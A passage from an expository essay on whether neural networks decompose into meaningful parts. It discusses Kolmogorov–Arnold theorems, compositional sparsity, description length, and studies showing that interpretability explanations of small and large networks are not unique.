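where b and c make σ run from 0 to 1. The number c is at most 2n + 2. Wherever any φₖ climbs steeply, σ climbs too, at no less than 1/c of the rate. Now relabel every axis by x = σ(y). As functions of x, the inner functions never climb at more than c times the rate of x, so they are Lipschitz.

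They also still work for every continuous f. In the old labels, f becomes f(σ(y₁), …, σ(yₙ)), which is continuous, so the original theorem supplies an outer function g for it. But this relabeled copy of f is distorted by all the steep climbs of σ, and it is usually rough even where f is smooth. The outer function g therefore has to be rougher to compensate for the tamer inner functions.

Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025), in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks*, report that attempts to impose the Lipschitz condition on both inner and outer functions lead to a large number of functions in total. They mention this, and the erratic functions that constructive proofs of the theorem tend to produce, as reasons to doubt that one-variable functions always make a decomposition easier to interpret.

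Schmidt-Hieber approaches the problem from the other side and asks how to pass the smoothness of f on to g. The formula that interleaves the digits of the inputs fails badly at this. In binary, with two inputs, labels just below 1/2 belong to points near (1/2, 1), and labels just above it belong to points near (1/2, 0). If f depends on the second input, g has to jump. Schmidt-Hieber's remedy is to double every binary digit and read the result in base three. The labels then contain only the digits 0 and 2, and there are gaps between them. The two neighbours on either side of 1/2 become 0.0222… and 0.2000… in base three, which are 1/3 and 2/3. On these labels g is continuous whenever f is. If f changes by at most Q·t^β when the inputs move by t, for some β no greater than 1, then

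|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ 2^β · Q · |x − y|^(β log 2/(n log 3)).

The guarantee weakens as n grows. With ten inputs and β = Q = 1, the exponent is about 0.063. Two labels one millionth apart may have values of g that differ by as much as 0.84, although f cannot vary by more than 1 over the whole cube. The exponent is the best possible for this formula. The set of labels has a fractional dimension of log 2/log 3, about 0.63, and dividing the exponent by this dimension gives β/n, which is Vitushkin's ratio for f. Schmidt-Hieber's formula therefore preserves exactly as much smoothness as the count allows. However, its inner function is discontinuous, and the formula offers no further benefit for targets with more than one derivative.

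Schmidt-Hieber also turns the formula into a network, which shows where the information about the target is stored. With ten inputs, each truncated to its first four binary digits, the layers that compute the labels need on the order of 40 weights, and these weights do not depend on the target's values. The last hidden layer, which represents g, has 2⁴⁰ + 1 units, about 1.1 trillion.

### Disturbing the hidden layer

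Poggio and Girosi worried about noise as well as generalisation. In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Stability*, Dzhenzher and Freedman (2025) studied an adversary that distorts the values of the inner functions. As in Dzhenzher's later version for discontinuous functions, a new g can make up for any distortion from a countable list, provided the distortion comes before the addition. A distortion after the addition could undo the inner functions and leave only sums of the form g₁(x) + g₂(y), none of which equals xy at all four points where x and y are each 1 or −1.

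This is a weaker kind of stability than resistance to noise, because whoever chooses the new g knows exactly what the adversary did. Dzhenzher and Freedman could not extend the result to continuous families of distortions, not even to simple shifts if all the terms have to share one g. As the shifts vary, the addresses of different boxes move past each other on the line. When two addresses with different values of f approach each other, g has to become arbitrarily steep between them.

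*Kolmogorov–Arnold against bounded translations* (Dzhenzher, 2026) removes the need to know the shift. If no shift is larger than C, the construction places the addresses in each term more than 2C apart and makes g flat within a distance C of each address. A shift then cannot move a sum off its flat stretch. The error bound holds for every input and every allowed shift, so the shift can change between inputs, as noise does.

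Robustness to shifts requires a very large range. With ten inputs, staircases of twenty steps and shifts of up to 0.01, each term has about 10¹³ addresses, which take up some 200 billion units of the line. The result is also only approximate, because the construction makes a single round of corrections. With 21 terms, the guaranteed error is hardly smaller than the error from answering zero everywhere. With 110 terms, the error from the gaps between boxes is at most a tenth of the target's maximum. The total error can then be small, but only if the boxes are small enough for the particular target, so the same inner functions no longer work for every f.

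### A smooth function that stores the answers

The parts of a decomposition can be very smooth and still be useless, so smoothness is not a reliable test of simplicity, even though the parts of the exact formula fail it. In *Lower bounds for approximation by MLP neural networks*, Maiorov and Pinkus (1999) proved that a network of fixed size, using a single activation function, can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy. This activation function is analytic, always increases, and climbs from 0 to 1 like an ordinary sigmoid. For n inputs, the second hidden layer has 6n + 3 units, each of which receives the outputs of 3n units in the first, so a network with ten inputs has 63 units in its second hidden layer, each fed by 30.

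*Elementary superexpressive activations* (Yarotsky, 2021) explains the proof. For functions of one variable, it resembles Ismailov's example with polynomials, in that the activation function contains a list of functions and the weights select the stretch that contains the right one. Kolmogorov's theorem extends the result to functions of many variables by reducing them to functions of one variable. Schmidt-Hieber adds that no program can compute this activation function.

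This does not contradict Vitushkin's result, because the network only approximates its targets and nothing limits the size or precision of its weights. With ten inputs, the network has few parts, all of them smooth, and 22,806 weights. Specifying a target with two derivatives to within ε = 0.01 takes about ten billion bits, so the weights must carry more than 400,000 binary digits each on average.

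Yarotsky shows that the peculiar activation function is unnecessary, because sine and arcsine are enough. The simplest version of the argument uses two weights, w and s, to store any list of N values between 0 and 1. The first step is to choose w so that the numbers sin(w), sin(2w), …, sin(Nw) have no rational relation to one another. Multiplying them all by s and keeping only the fractional parts gives N new numbers. As s grows, these numbers eventually come as close as one likes to the desired list, but s may have to be very large. If the fractional parts behave like independent random numbers, getting 100 of them within 0.1 of their targets takes a value of s around 5¹⁰⁰, or 10⁷⁰. Writing down such a number takes about 230 bits, roughly what it would take to write down the list itself to the same accuracy.

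Counting parameters is therefore no better than counting units. *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* concludes that some networks with finitely many parameters have an infinite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. This dimension is the largest number of points that a family of functions can sort into two groups in every possible way. When it is infinite, a network can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will get the next point right.

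Networks in practical use mostly do not have this problem. Yarotsky proves that the usual activation functions lack the property unless they involve periodic functions such as the sine. A theorem of Askold Khovanskii limits how often a network of fixed size with non-periodic units of this kind can cross zero, whatever its weights, so the network cannot match a target that crosses more often. Limits on the weights have a similar effect. *Analytic Regularity and Approximation Limits of Coefficient-Constrained Shallow Networks* (2026) uses such limits to derive a lower bound on the error of networks with analytic units.

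### Description length as the test of simplicity

A better test is description length, the number of bits needed to specify all the parts and their connections to a given accuracy. It correctly identifies all three constructions as complex. Kolmogorov's outer function is a single part with an enormous description. Kurková's network has simple units, but so many that its description is long. The network of Maiorov and Pinkus needs many bits to specify the digits of its weights. The first and third constructions would pass a test that counted parts, and the second and third would pass a test of smoothness.

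Functions in the same class can also differ in description length. The counting argument applies to typical functions, and some functions of ten variables are far from typical. For example, the product of ten positive numbers is the exponential of the sum of their logarithms, a formula that fits on one line whatever the required accuracy. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks were designed in the hope that many functions of practical interest also have smooth decompositions. Poggio later turned to the functions that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

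A trained network cannot compute a typical function either, because its weights describe the function it computes. If it has 100,000 weights of 16 bits each, 1.6 million bits specify that function, whereas a typical function of ten variables with two derivatives takes ten billion bits at ε = 0.01. This restricts what the network can compute, but the restriction doesn't come from training, because the same network with random weights takes no more bits to specify.

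To simplify a network, a decomposition must have parts whose complete description is shorter than the list of weights. The outer function in Kolmogorov's formula can always be described briefly as the result of applying the construction with boxes to this particular network, but that description includes the whole network, so it cannot simplify it. For the third premise of the argument to hold, someone would have to find parts with a complete description shorter than the weights, and Kolmogorov's theorem gives no reason to think that such parts exist.

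## Why every efficiently computable function splits into small parts

Kolmogorov's theorem covers every continuous function, whether easy or hard to compute. So does the universal approximation theorem, which states that a neural network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes. The activation function can be any continuous function except a polynomial.

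"Enough" can be a very large number. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, give the usual estimate for functions of d variables with s continuous derivatives. To guarantee an error of at most ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of

ε^(−d/s)

parameters. The exponent comes from counting the terms of polynomials. Polynomials of degree k approximate such a function with an error of about k^(−s), so an error of ε takes a degree of about ε^(−1/s). A polynomial of degree k in d variables has on the order of k^d terms, which gives the estimate. In 1989 Ronald DeVore and colleagues proved that no other method does better if its parameters change continuously with the target. That condition excludes tricks such as storing all the answers in the digits of one weight.

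Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. Poggio (2026) calculates in *A Perspective* that approximating a function with 1,000 inputs and one derivative to an error of 0.1 takes about 10^1000 parameters. Networks that classify small photographs have about 3,000 inputs but need only a few million parameters. The functions they approximate must therefore have some structure beyond smoothness, but the universal approximation theorem doesn't indicate what that structure is.

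### Small parts from a fast computation

Poggio and several co-authors propose that the missing structure is compositional sparsity. A function of d variables is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of polynomially many functions, each depending on at most c variables, where c is a small constant. "Polynomially many" means at most a fixed power of d, such as d² or d³.

Adding two eight-digit binary numbers is a function of 16 variables, and a complete table of the answers has 65,536 rows. The schoolbook method goes column by column. Each column takes two digits and a carry, and produces one digit of the answer and a new carry. Five two-input logic gates can do this for one column, so 40 gates replace the table. For 64-digit numbers, 320 gates replace a table with about 3 × 10³⁸ rows.

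Poggio and Fraser argued that every efficiently computable function splits into small parts, and *Position* proves it. A function is efficiently computable if a Turing machine can compute it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. At each step it reads one symbol from a tape, writes another in its place, updates its internal state and moves its head one cell along the tape, following a finite table of rules.

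We can turn such a machine into a circuit by writing out the whole tape after every step and marking where the head is and what state it is in. Each step gets one row, and the rows form a chart. A machine that runs for T steps reaches at most about T cells, so the chart has roughly T rows and T columns. The head moves only one cell at a time, so the content of each cell depends only on the same cell and its two neighbours in the row above. A fixed number of logic gates can compute each cell from those three, and the same arrangement of gates works for every cell, so the whole circuit needs a constant times T² gates.

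*Position* cites a conversion that needs fewer gates, on the order of T log T. If the machine takes a million steps, that is about 20 million gates instead of a trillion, ignoring constants. Some gates may have many inputs, but a tree of two-input gates can replace each one. For example, an AND gate with 12 inputs becomes 11 gates on four levels. The final circuit has polynomially many gates with two inputs each, as the definition requires.

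This proof restates the standard fact about computers that any computation can be done in local steps. It uses no facts about learning or the tasks people give networks.

Because circuits work with bits and neural networks work with real numbers, *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) fixes a precision of n bits for each input and m bits for each output. For each choice of n and m, there is a circuit whose size is polynomial in n + m. A few neurons can compute each gate. For inputs of 0 or 1, max(0, x + y − 1) gives an AND gate and 1 − x gives a NOT gate, which together are enough to build any circuit. A neural network of polynomial size can therefore carry out any efficient computation if it receives its inputs as bits. However, adding one digit of accuracy changes the circuit, and the theorem doesn't require the new parts to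 resemble the old ones.

### Seven small tables instead of one large one

How much a network can save depends on whether it can use the structure of its target. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep*, use this example with eight variables:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

If each variable takes ten values, a table for f has 10⁸ entries. If each input to h₁ to h₇ also takes ten values, their tables have 100 entries each, or 700 in total.

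Poggio and colleagues prove a similar result for networks. If the functions have one continuous derivative, a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network whose connections match the target's structure needs about (d − 1)·ε^(−2), which *Position* rounds to d·ε^(−2). For d = 8 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the shallow network needs 10⁸ parameters and the deep one needs 800. If the functions have a second continuous derivative, the figures fall to 10,000 and 80, so smoothness helps both networks and narrows the gap between them.

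The proof approximates each part separately and then bounds how the errors build up. An error in h₁ changes an input of h₅, which changes an input of h₇. Because the parts have bounded slopes, each level multiplies the incoming error by at most some constant and then adds its own error. If that constant is 2, the final error with the three levels here is at most seven times the error of a single part. With twenty levels, the bound rises to about a million times. The ignored constants can therefore be large when a computation has many levels.

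The figure for shallow networks applies to functions known only to be smooth, so a particular function with a tree structure might be much easier for a shallow network to approximate. Poggio and colleagues give the example of addition, where depth does not help at all. But Matus Telgarsky constructed functions that oscillate so often that a shallow network needs exponentially many units to approximate them, while a deep network of modest size computes them exactly.

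The guarantee for deep networks holds only if their wiring contains the wiring of the target function. A densely connected network contains many possible wirings, but training has to set all of its weights, including those the target doesn't need. Poggio and colleagues tested how much the right wiring matters by training networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Two of the networks had units that received input only from a small patch of the layer below. One reused the same weights at every position, as convolutional networks do, and the other did not. Both clearly outperformed fully connected networks. This suggests that recognising objects in photographs has local structure that a network can use, though here the researchers had built the locality in by hand.

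These rates do not automatically apply to every efficiently computable function. They assume that the parts are smooth functions of real numbers, but the parts in the proof about Turing machines are logic gates. Even reading the first binary digit of a real number is a discontinuous operation. The general result guarantees only a network of polynomial size at each precision, not the favourable exponent of 2.

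Earlier guarantees about learning compositional functions required fewer parameters than training examples, but large modern networks often have far more. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) limits the size of the weights instead of their number. Its estimate of the examples needed depends mainly on how many inputs each part has, even if the network is extremely wide. But the guarantee is weaker. For a function of two variables with bounded slope, halving the squared error takes 256 times as many examples under this bound, compared with four times as many at the best possible rate. Huang and colleagues do not know whether the bound can be improved. It also applies only to the network that fits the examples best within the limit on the weights, and they do not show that ordinary training finds that network.

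### Why Poggio rejected one theorem and defends another

Poggio co-authored most of this work, and in 1989 he and Girosi called Kolmogorov's theorem irrelevant to learning. The two positions are compatible. Kolmogorov's formula moves the complexity of a hard function into one of its parts. Under compositional sparsity, if the parts are gates, they can't hold that complexity, because there are only 16 possible gates with two inputs. The complexity has to be in the number of gates and how they connect.

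We can measure the difference by description length. Specifying a gate takes four bits for its type, plus the addresses of its two inputs. In a circuit with a million gates, each address takes about 20 bits, so the whole circuit takes at most about 44 million bits. The description length of Kolmogorov's outer function has no comparable limit. Most functions have no small circuit, so the theorem about efficient computation covers only a special class of functions, unlike Kolmogorov's theorem, which covers every continuous function.

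This improves the argument about meaningful parts, because the parts are simple in themselves and their number is at least not exponential. But the first premise now covers fewer functions, so the second premise, that the network's function belongs to the class, has to rule out some functions. Practical networks still satisfy it easily, because a computer can evaluate them quickly. Poggio concludes that every AI model computes a function that splits up in this way, whether or not the split is visible in the trained network.

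### Learning as a search for programs

A stronger hypothesis, which has circulated among researchers for years, is that deep learning works because training searches for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a composition of small pieces that each interact with only a few others, and the values passed between them can be bits or real numbers. The theoretical model for this search is Solomonoff induction, which covers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, but according to the hypothesis, gradient descent achieves something similar with a feasible amount of computation.

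The most direct evidence comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. A small network trained on modular addition learned a trigonometric method. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced connections in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found a unit for cars that combines the outputs of units for windows, wheels and car bodies. Other units reuse the same simple detectors, much as programs reuse subroutines.

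Indirect evidence also comes from a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained the same image classifiers on correct labels and on random ones. The networks fitted both, but they could classify new images only after training on the correct labels. We would expect this if training favours short programs, because a short program can capture the regularities that correct labels follow and random labels lack. However, any preference for regular functions would produce the same result, whether or not those functions have separate parts.

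Most neurons in large networks are hard to interpret. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that this may not count against it, and they compare a network to a computer chip. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor that ran early video games. They disabled one transistor at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the three games they tested. But these transistors are not specific to one game. They perform basic operations, such as adding digits, that different games need at different times. The chip was running a program, but studying single transistors did not reveal it. A network's program might likewise be spread over many neurons, each of which takes part in several operations.

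The comparison shows that a network with messy neurons could still have a program. It does not show that the network has one, because we know independently that people wrote programs for the chip, while whether a network has one is in dispute. Evidence for the hypothesis therefore has to come from networks where researchers do find an algorithm. So far, the complete and convincing examples are mostly small networks or ones with tight constraints.

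The hypothesis also lacks a precise definition of what it means for a network to contain a program. If we gradually move a network's weights from values that implement some subroutine to values that do not, the outputs also change gradually, and there may be no point where one program clearly ends and another begins. No one has yet explained in general how small adjustments to weights can find short programs without an impossibly long search.

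### A composition whatever the weights

A trained network is already a compositionally sparse form of the function it computes, so we learn little from a theorem that such a form must exist. The network runs by doing multiplications, additions and activation functions, each with one or two inputs. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 784 inputs each performs 784,000 multiplications and about as many additions. These counts would be the same if the weights were random. So, like Kolmogorov's theorem, this theorem cannot be evidence that training has created any special parts.

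The theorem is even less informative about a single network than it sounds, because "polynomially many" describes how the number of parts grows as the inputs become longer. If a network has a fixed number of inputs, any number of parts is below some polynomial. To get an actual figure, we have to count the network's own operations.

Defenders of the program-synthesis hypothesis accept that every network is trivially a composition. They compare its architecture to a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of general-purpose logic elements that an engineer can configure as a particular circuit. On this view, the architecture is the grid, the weights are the configuration, and the interesting claim is that training finds a configuration with a structure of its own. This answer is reasonable, but their whole case then depends on what training does, which the theorem does not cover.

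Poggio tries to draw a testable prediction from the theorem about transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers alternate layers of ordinary neurons with attention layers, and Poggio predicts that most of the ordinary neurons' weights are unnecessary. The number of weights each neuron needs should depend on how many inputs the underlying parts have, not on the width of the network. Researchers should therefore be able to remove nearly all the weights with little retraining, and Poggio cites reports of language models that still work well after up to 99 per cent of them are removed.

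The theorem alone does not imply that a trained network will survive the deletion of most of its weights, because a network can densely compute a function that has a sparse representation. For example, a layer whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution computes an efficiently computable function, so the theorem applies to it. Yet if the inputs are independent and equally variable, the largest 1 per cent of the weights account for only about 8 per cent of the variance of the output, and deleting the rest would ruin the output. If trained networks do survive such deletion, that is evidence about training, since the theorem is consistent with either result.

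### Too many gates, and none with a name

A polynomial number of parts can still be far too many to study. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes roughly 1,500 gates. A language model with a billion weights performs about a billion multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes, so the corresponding circuit has well over a trillion gates.

Listing the gates does not simplify the network either. The 100,000 weights of the earlier network, at 16 bits each, take up 1.6 million bits. If the network uses each weight once, its multiplications alone correspond to about 150 million gates. A list of those gates and their connections takes almost nine billion bits, more than 5,000 times as many as the weights. A shorter description of the circuit exists, but it consists of the weights and the rule for running the network.

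A person is also unlikely to be able to explain an individual gate in terms of the task. A typical gate might compute whether there is a carry in the seventh column of one multiplication. We can state exactly what it does, but the statement is about arithmetic, not words or images.

Engineers make sense of a computer by grouping gates into adders, adders into arithmetic units, and so on up to programs with named variables. Researchers may be able to find similar groups in networks, but the proof doesn't provide any. In the circuit built from the Turing machine, the only units larger than gates are the cells and rows of the chart, which look the same whether the machine is sorting names or translating a sentence. Any groups like the engineers' would have to come from training, since nobody designs them into a network as they do with a chip.

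### Small circuits that no one can learn

Even when a function has a small and simple circuit, training may be unable to find it. *Position* itself stresses a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all small Boolean circuits from examples, however it represents the functions it learns. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on the assumption that they exist.

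The construction starts with a secret key of, say, 128 bits and a procedure that stretches any key into 256 bits that no efficient test can tell from random ones. The first bit of the input determines whether the left or right half of the result becomes the new key. The second bit does the same with the new key, and so on until the input runs out. The last key is the output. A 128-bit input requires applying the procedure 128 times, so the whole function is a composition of polynomially many gates. But without the original key, no efficient learner can predict the output for a new input better than guessing, however many examples it has seen within its limited running time. If it could, its predictions would provide an efficient test that distinguishes the outputs from random bits.

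Here, a short program made up of a simple procedure and a 128-bit key explains all the examples perfectly. A network trained on the examples could memorise them but could not find this program. The program-synthesis hypothesis is therefore false if it means that training always finds the simplest explanation.

Defenders can answer that nobody trains networks on cryptographic functions and expects them to succeed, and that the tasks on which networks do succeed must be easier. *Position* describes several classes of compositional functions that algorithms can learn efficiently. One contains sums of a few products of variables. With 100 variables and ten products, the number of examples needed is on the order of 10,000, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Another contains staircase functions such as

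x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where each x is 1 or −1. The product x₁x₂x₃ would be hard to discover by itself, because knowing only one or two of its variables reveals nothing about its value. In a staircase, each term adds one variable to a product that the learner has already found. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient descent can learn such functions in polynomial time if it trains specially designed networks layer by layer.

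Learning also becomes much easier when the examples include intermediate results. If they show the inputs and output of every gate, four observations are enough to learn each two-input gate, one for each combination of inputs. *Position* uses this idea to show that any efficiently computable function is learnable if there are training examples for each part of one of its decompositions. Poggio's 2026 claim that efficient computability makes functions learnable in practice needs the same condition, because the cryptographic functions still can't be learned in practice without examples of the intermediate steps.

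Text often contains intermediate steps, such as the lines of a calculation or the stages of an argument. *Position* suggests that this helps to explain how language models learn to reason. It also cites a study in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They examined the model's activations and found features for Texas that contributed to the answer, Austin. In this case the intermediate step has an obvious human meaning.

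When the training data include intermediate steps written by people, a model has some reason to represent those steps in human terms. This is a better argument for meaningful parts than the theorem, although a model can write human-like steps and still compute each word in some other way. The steps also favour one decomposition over others, since the carries in a written sum belong to the schoolbook method and not to every method of addition. Data with only questions and answers don't indicate which method to use, and *Position* lists as an open problem how a network selects one of the many decompositions a function may have.

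## One function, many decompositions

Even if a function splits into a manageable number of simple parts, a different set of parts may work equally well. The fourth premise of the argument rules this out by requiring the decomposition to be unique or nearly unique. Neither theorem discussed so far supports it. Kolmogorov's formula works with almost any choice of inner functions, and anyone can enlarge a circuit of logic gates by adding two NOT gates that cancel out.

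Compositions are hardly ever unique, for a simple reason. If f(x) = g(h(x)), we can take any invertible function a and write

f(x) = g(a⁻¹(a(h(x)))).

One part could instead compute a(h(x)), and the other could apply a⁻¹ and then g. The outputs would be the same, but the value passed between the parts would be different. If h returns a single number, the change may be as harmless as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If h returns several numbers, a can mix them. The formula that multiplies using squares begins by mixing x and y in this way, replacing them with x + y and x − y.

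Singling out one decomposition therefore requires further conditions. In statistics, an explanation is called identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated conditions. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with coins. With enough tosses, we can learn a biased coin's probability of heads. But if a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads when the number is positive, the probability of heads depends only on μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69 per cent of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. We cannot distinguish these from any number of tosses, so it would be futile to interpret the estimated mean.

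### Independent components in infinitely many ways

Statistical independence looks like a promising condition because people often think of the real causes behind data as independent. Two variables are independent if knowing one reveals nothing about the other.

The condition works for linear mixtures. Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices. Independent component analysis looks for weighted sums of the recordings that are independent of each other. If at most one of the voices follows a normal distribution, these sums are the original voices, apart from their order and volume. A sum of independent signals is closer to a normal distribution than the signals themselves, so the least normal combinations are the unmixed voices. The method fails if both voices follow normal distributions, because the rescaled data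 points then form a round cloud and every rotation of the axes gives independent components.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that a nonlinear mixture has infinitely many solutions, whatever the distributions, if nothing limits the mixing function. They started from a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s.

Take the heights and weights of a large population. Taller people tend to be heavier, so the two variables are not independent. Now replace each person's height with its percentile in the whole population, and each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height, the weight percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so someone's height percentile no longer helps us guess their weight percentile. The new numbers are independent. They also lose no information, because we can work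 back from them to the height and the weight. In symbols,

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

With more variables, each one becomes a percentile among the cases that match on all the earlier ones.

Starting with weight gives different components. Suppose height and weight are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. Someone of average weight who is two standard deviations taller than average gets percentiles 98 and 12 if we start with height, but 50 and 99 if we start with weight.

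*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes how to get infinitely many more solutions. The method converts each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable, so that the points form a round cloud. It then rotates the cloud by any angle, which leaves its distribution unchanged, and converts the values back to percentiles. A rotation of 45 degrees turns 98 and 12 into 99 and 72. The new components are also independent, but each mixes the previous two.

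Gresele and colleagues note that Darmois's construction also produces independent components when the causes of the data were not independent. Finding such components is therefore not evidence of independent causes, just as a Kolmogorov–Arnold formula for a network is not evidence that the network has special parts.

Machine learning researchers met the same obstacle when they tried to train networks to find the factors behind images, such as an object's shape, size and position, without labels. They call a representation disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in it. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that learning such a representation from unlabeled data is impossible without further assumptions. Any two or more independent factors can be scrambled, in infinitely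 many invertible ways, into new numbers that each depend on every factor but have the same joint distribution as the factors. A generator that unscrambles the new numbers before drawing produces the same images with the same frequencies. The images alone therefore cannot determine which set of numbers is the real one, and no representation is disentangled with respect to both.

Locatello and colleagues leave open whether the task can be done in practice. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but only if it makes the right assumptions about that structure. They tested six existing methods by training more than 12,000 models, with six settings per method, seven data sets, and 50 random seeds for every combination. The seed and the settings mattered more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

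### All the explanations of a tiny network

These theorems apply to a learner that has only data. Interpretability researchers can also read a network's weights and change its activations, which might be enough to eliminate every explanation but one.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests this on networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They then searched for explanations using the field's two common approaches.

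One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested the network's subgraphs by removing everything outside each one, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate so that the neuron's activations matched the gate's outputs, given the labels of the neurons feeding it. On average, a circuit had 535.8 valid labellings.

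The other way is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Here an explanation consists of a Boolean formula and an alignment map, which assigns each intermediate variable of the formula to some neurons and translates their activations into 0 or 1. To test a variable, one runs the network on one input, records the activations of the variable's neurons, and pastes them into a run on another input. One then makes the same swap in the formula. The alignment is perfect if the network and the formula give the same output for every such swap. Méloux and colleagues tried two of the 56 XOR formulas of the allowed depth on this network and found 159 perfect alignment maps, with some for each formula.

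Together, the two searches found 45,702 explanations that passed their tests perfectly. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way but differ in the algorithm or its location. By this definition, most of the 45,702 are incompatible.

The details of another network with the same layout suggest that the count probably overstates the disagreement. One of its circuits has 24 labellings. Half of them label a certain neuron as a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1), and the other half label it as a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0). The two labels place the cut between 0 and 1 at different activations. The positions of the cuts imply that the neuron has three levels of activation: high when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. The neuron in effect counts the ones, and the labels conflict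 because they describe three levels with a two-valued variable. Four formulas had perfect alignment maps in this network, but all four build XOR from "A or B" and "A and B" or their negations, some with redundant steps. The maps differ more in location, since either of two neurons can serve as "A or B".

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, and the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they searched for circuits first, and from 8 to 3,700 when they searched for algorithms first. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment map, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros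 from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

Several explanations of the same network can tie for simplest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either neuron alone is a perfect circuit. Both circuits are as small as possible, so preferring smaller circuits doesn't help us choose between them. Intervening on single neurons rules out both. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit consisting of B alone still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit consisting of A alone in the same way. The only explanation left contains both neurons, which is correct because the network has a spare copy of X.

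### Circuits in language models

No one can list every circuit in a language model, but one can list every subset of a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters from three families. Each question took two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and overwrote their activations with those from a run on the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as France, above the final one, Paris. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

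Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model weakly favored the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where it strongly favored it. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so the comparison is exploratory.

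A single mechanism can explain this. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so any group whose combined effect reached a threshold could change the answer. Similarly, in a single close election, many separate groups of voters could each have changed the result by switching sides. A claim that "these neurons" produce an answer can therefore be wrong to imply that no other group does, even if the underlying process is the same throughout.

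*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) draws a similar distinction. In Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, a discovery algorithm found different circuits for the same task when the input statistics changed. The circuits were functionally interchangeable, so their differences did not reflect different computations. This suggests that non-uniqueness persists in larger models but is partly superficial. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, each within defensible limits, and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. The two findings are compatible, since one study varied the inputs and the other varied the analysis, but the differences between circuits in the second study are harder to dismiss as differences in wiring.

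### How sparsity can make the parts unique

Several conditions can restore uniqueness. For nonlinear mixtures, Hyvärinen and colleagues review results that use changes in the data over time or differences between known groups. Requiring the components to be independent in every period or group adds many constraints, and under some technical assumptions only the true components satisfy them. Other results assume limits on the mixing function.

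The condition closest to current interpretability research is sparsity, on which sparse autoencoders rely. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out when sparse data determine the dictionary of directions behind them. Suppose that every data point is

y = Aa,

where the columns of A are m directions in a space of n dimensions, and the code a has at most k nonzero entries. The number of directions, m, can be larger than n.

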